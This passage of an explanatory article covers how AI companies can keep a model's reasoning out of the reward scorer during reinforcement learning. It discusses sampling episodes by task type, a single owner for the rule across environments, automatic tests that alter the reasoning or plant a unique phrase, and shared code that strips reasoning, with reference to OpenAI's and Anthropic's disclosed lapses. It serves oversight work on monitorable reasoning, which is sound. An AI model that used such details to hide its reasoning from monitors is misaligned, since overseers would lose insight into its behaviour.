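A company can also read episodes from each kind of task instead of sampling at random. The smaller error affected only one kind of request, so a random sample was very unlikely to include it. If the company had 1,000 kinds of task, reading one episode of each would take about 33 hours instead of 1,000 hours, and it would find the error as long as every episode of the affected kind contained it. Redwood also suggests directing some checks at the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where most of the episodes with the smaller error occurred.

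### A rule, an owner and an automatic test

A written rule is a weak safeguard when many teams have to follow it separately. Suppose 50 teams each build one environment, and each has a 98% chance of keeping the reasoning away from the scorer. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reminding everyone might raise each team's chance of success to 99%, but the chance of at least one violation would still be about 40%.

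An engineer who builds an office task can check that task, but can't know what 49 other teams have done. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the full set of environments and have the power to keep a faulty one out of training. If Redwood's guess about Anthropic is right, nobody there had that job for this rule.

The person in charge would not have to read every episode. Redwood proposes an automatic test that takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and scores it again. If the score changes by more than a language model's scores usually vary on the same episode, the scorer is probably using the reasoning.

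This test could miss a scorer that receives the reasoning but rarely changes its score in response. A more direct test would be to insert a unique phrase into the reasoning and search for it in the text the scorer receives. That would show whether the scorer had access to the reasoning, even if the score stayed the same.

OpenAI's first scan found the violations after the affected models had finished training, too late to prevent them. Testing each new environment when a team submits it would be early enough to prevent a violation. It would also alert the engineer who wrote the code while they still remembered it, and that timing made a large difference to Infer's fix rate at Facebook.

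A company could go further by having shared code remove the reasoning before any scorer receives the record. A team that needed the reasoning for an experiment would need the owner's approval. Redwood mentions infrastructure changes only in general terms, and neither company's disclosure shows whether it has made this change.

The written rule would still be necessary to define what the test should count as a violation. For example, Anthropic reports a second exception to its practice, in which it used tools that could read the reasoning to filter some training examples that were based on earlier models' transcripts. That happened outside reinforcement learning, so a test of the scoring code would not detect it. The rule's owner would have to decide whether to allow such filtering and, if not, add a separate check for it.
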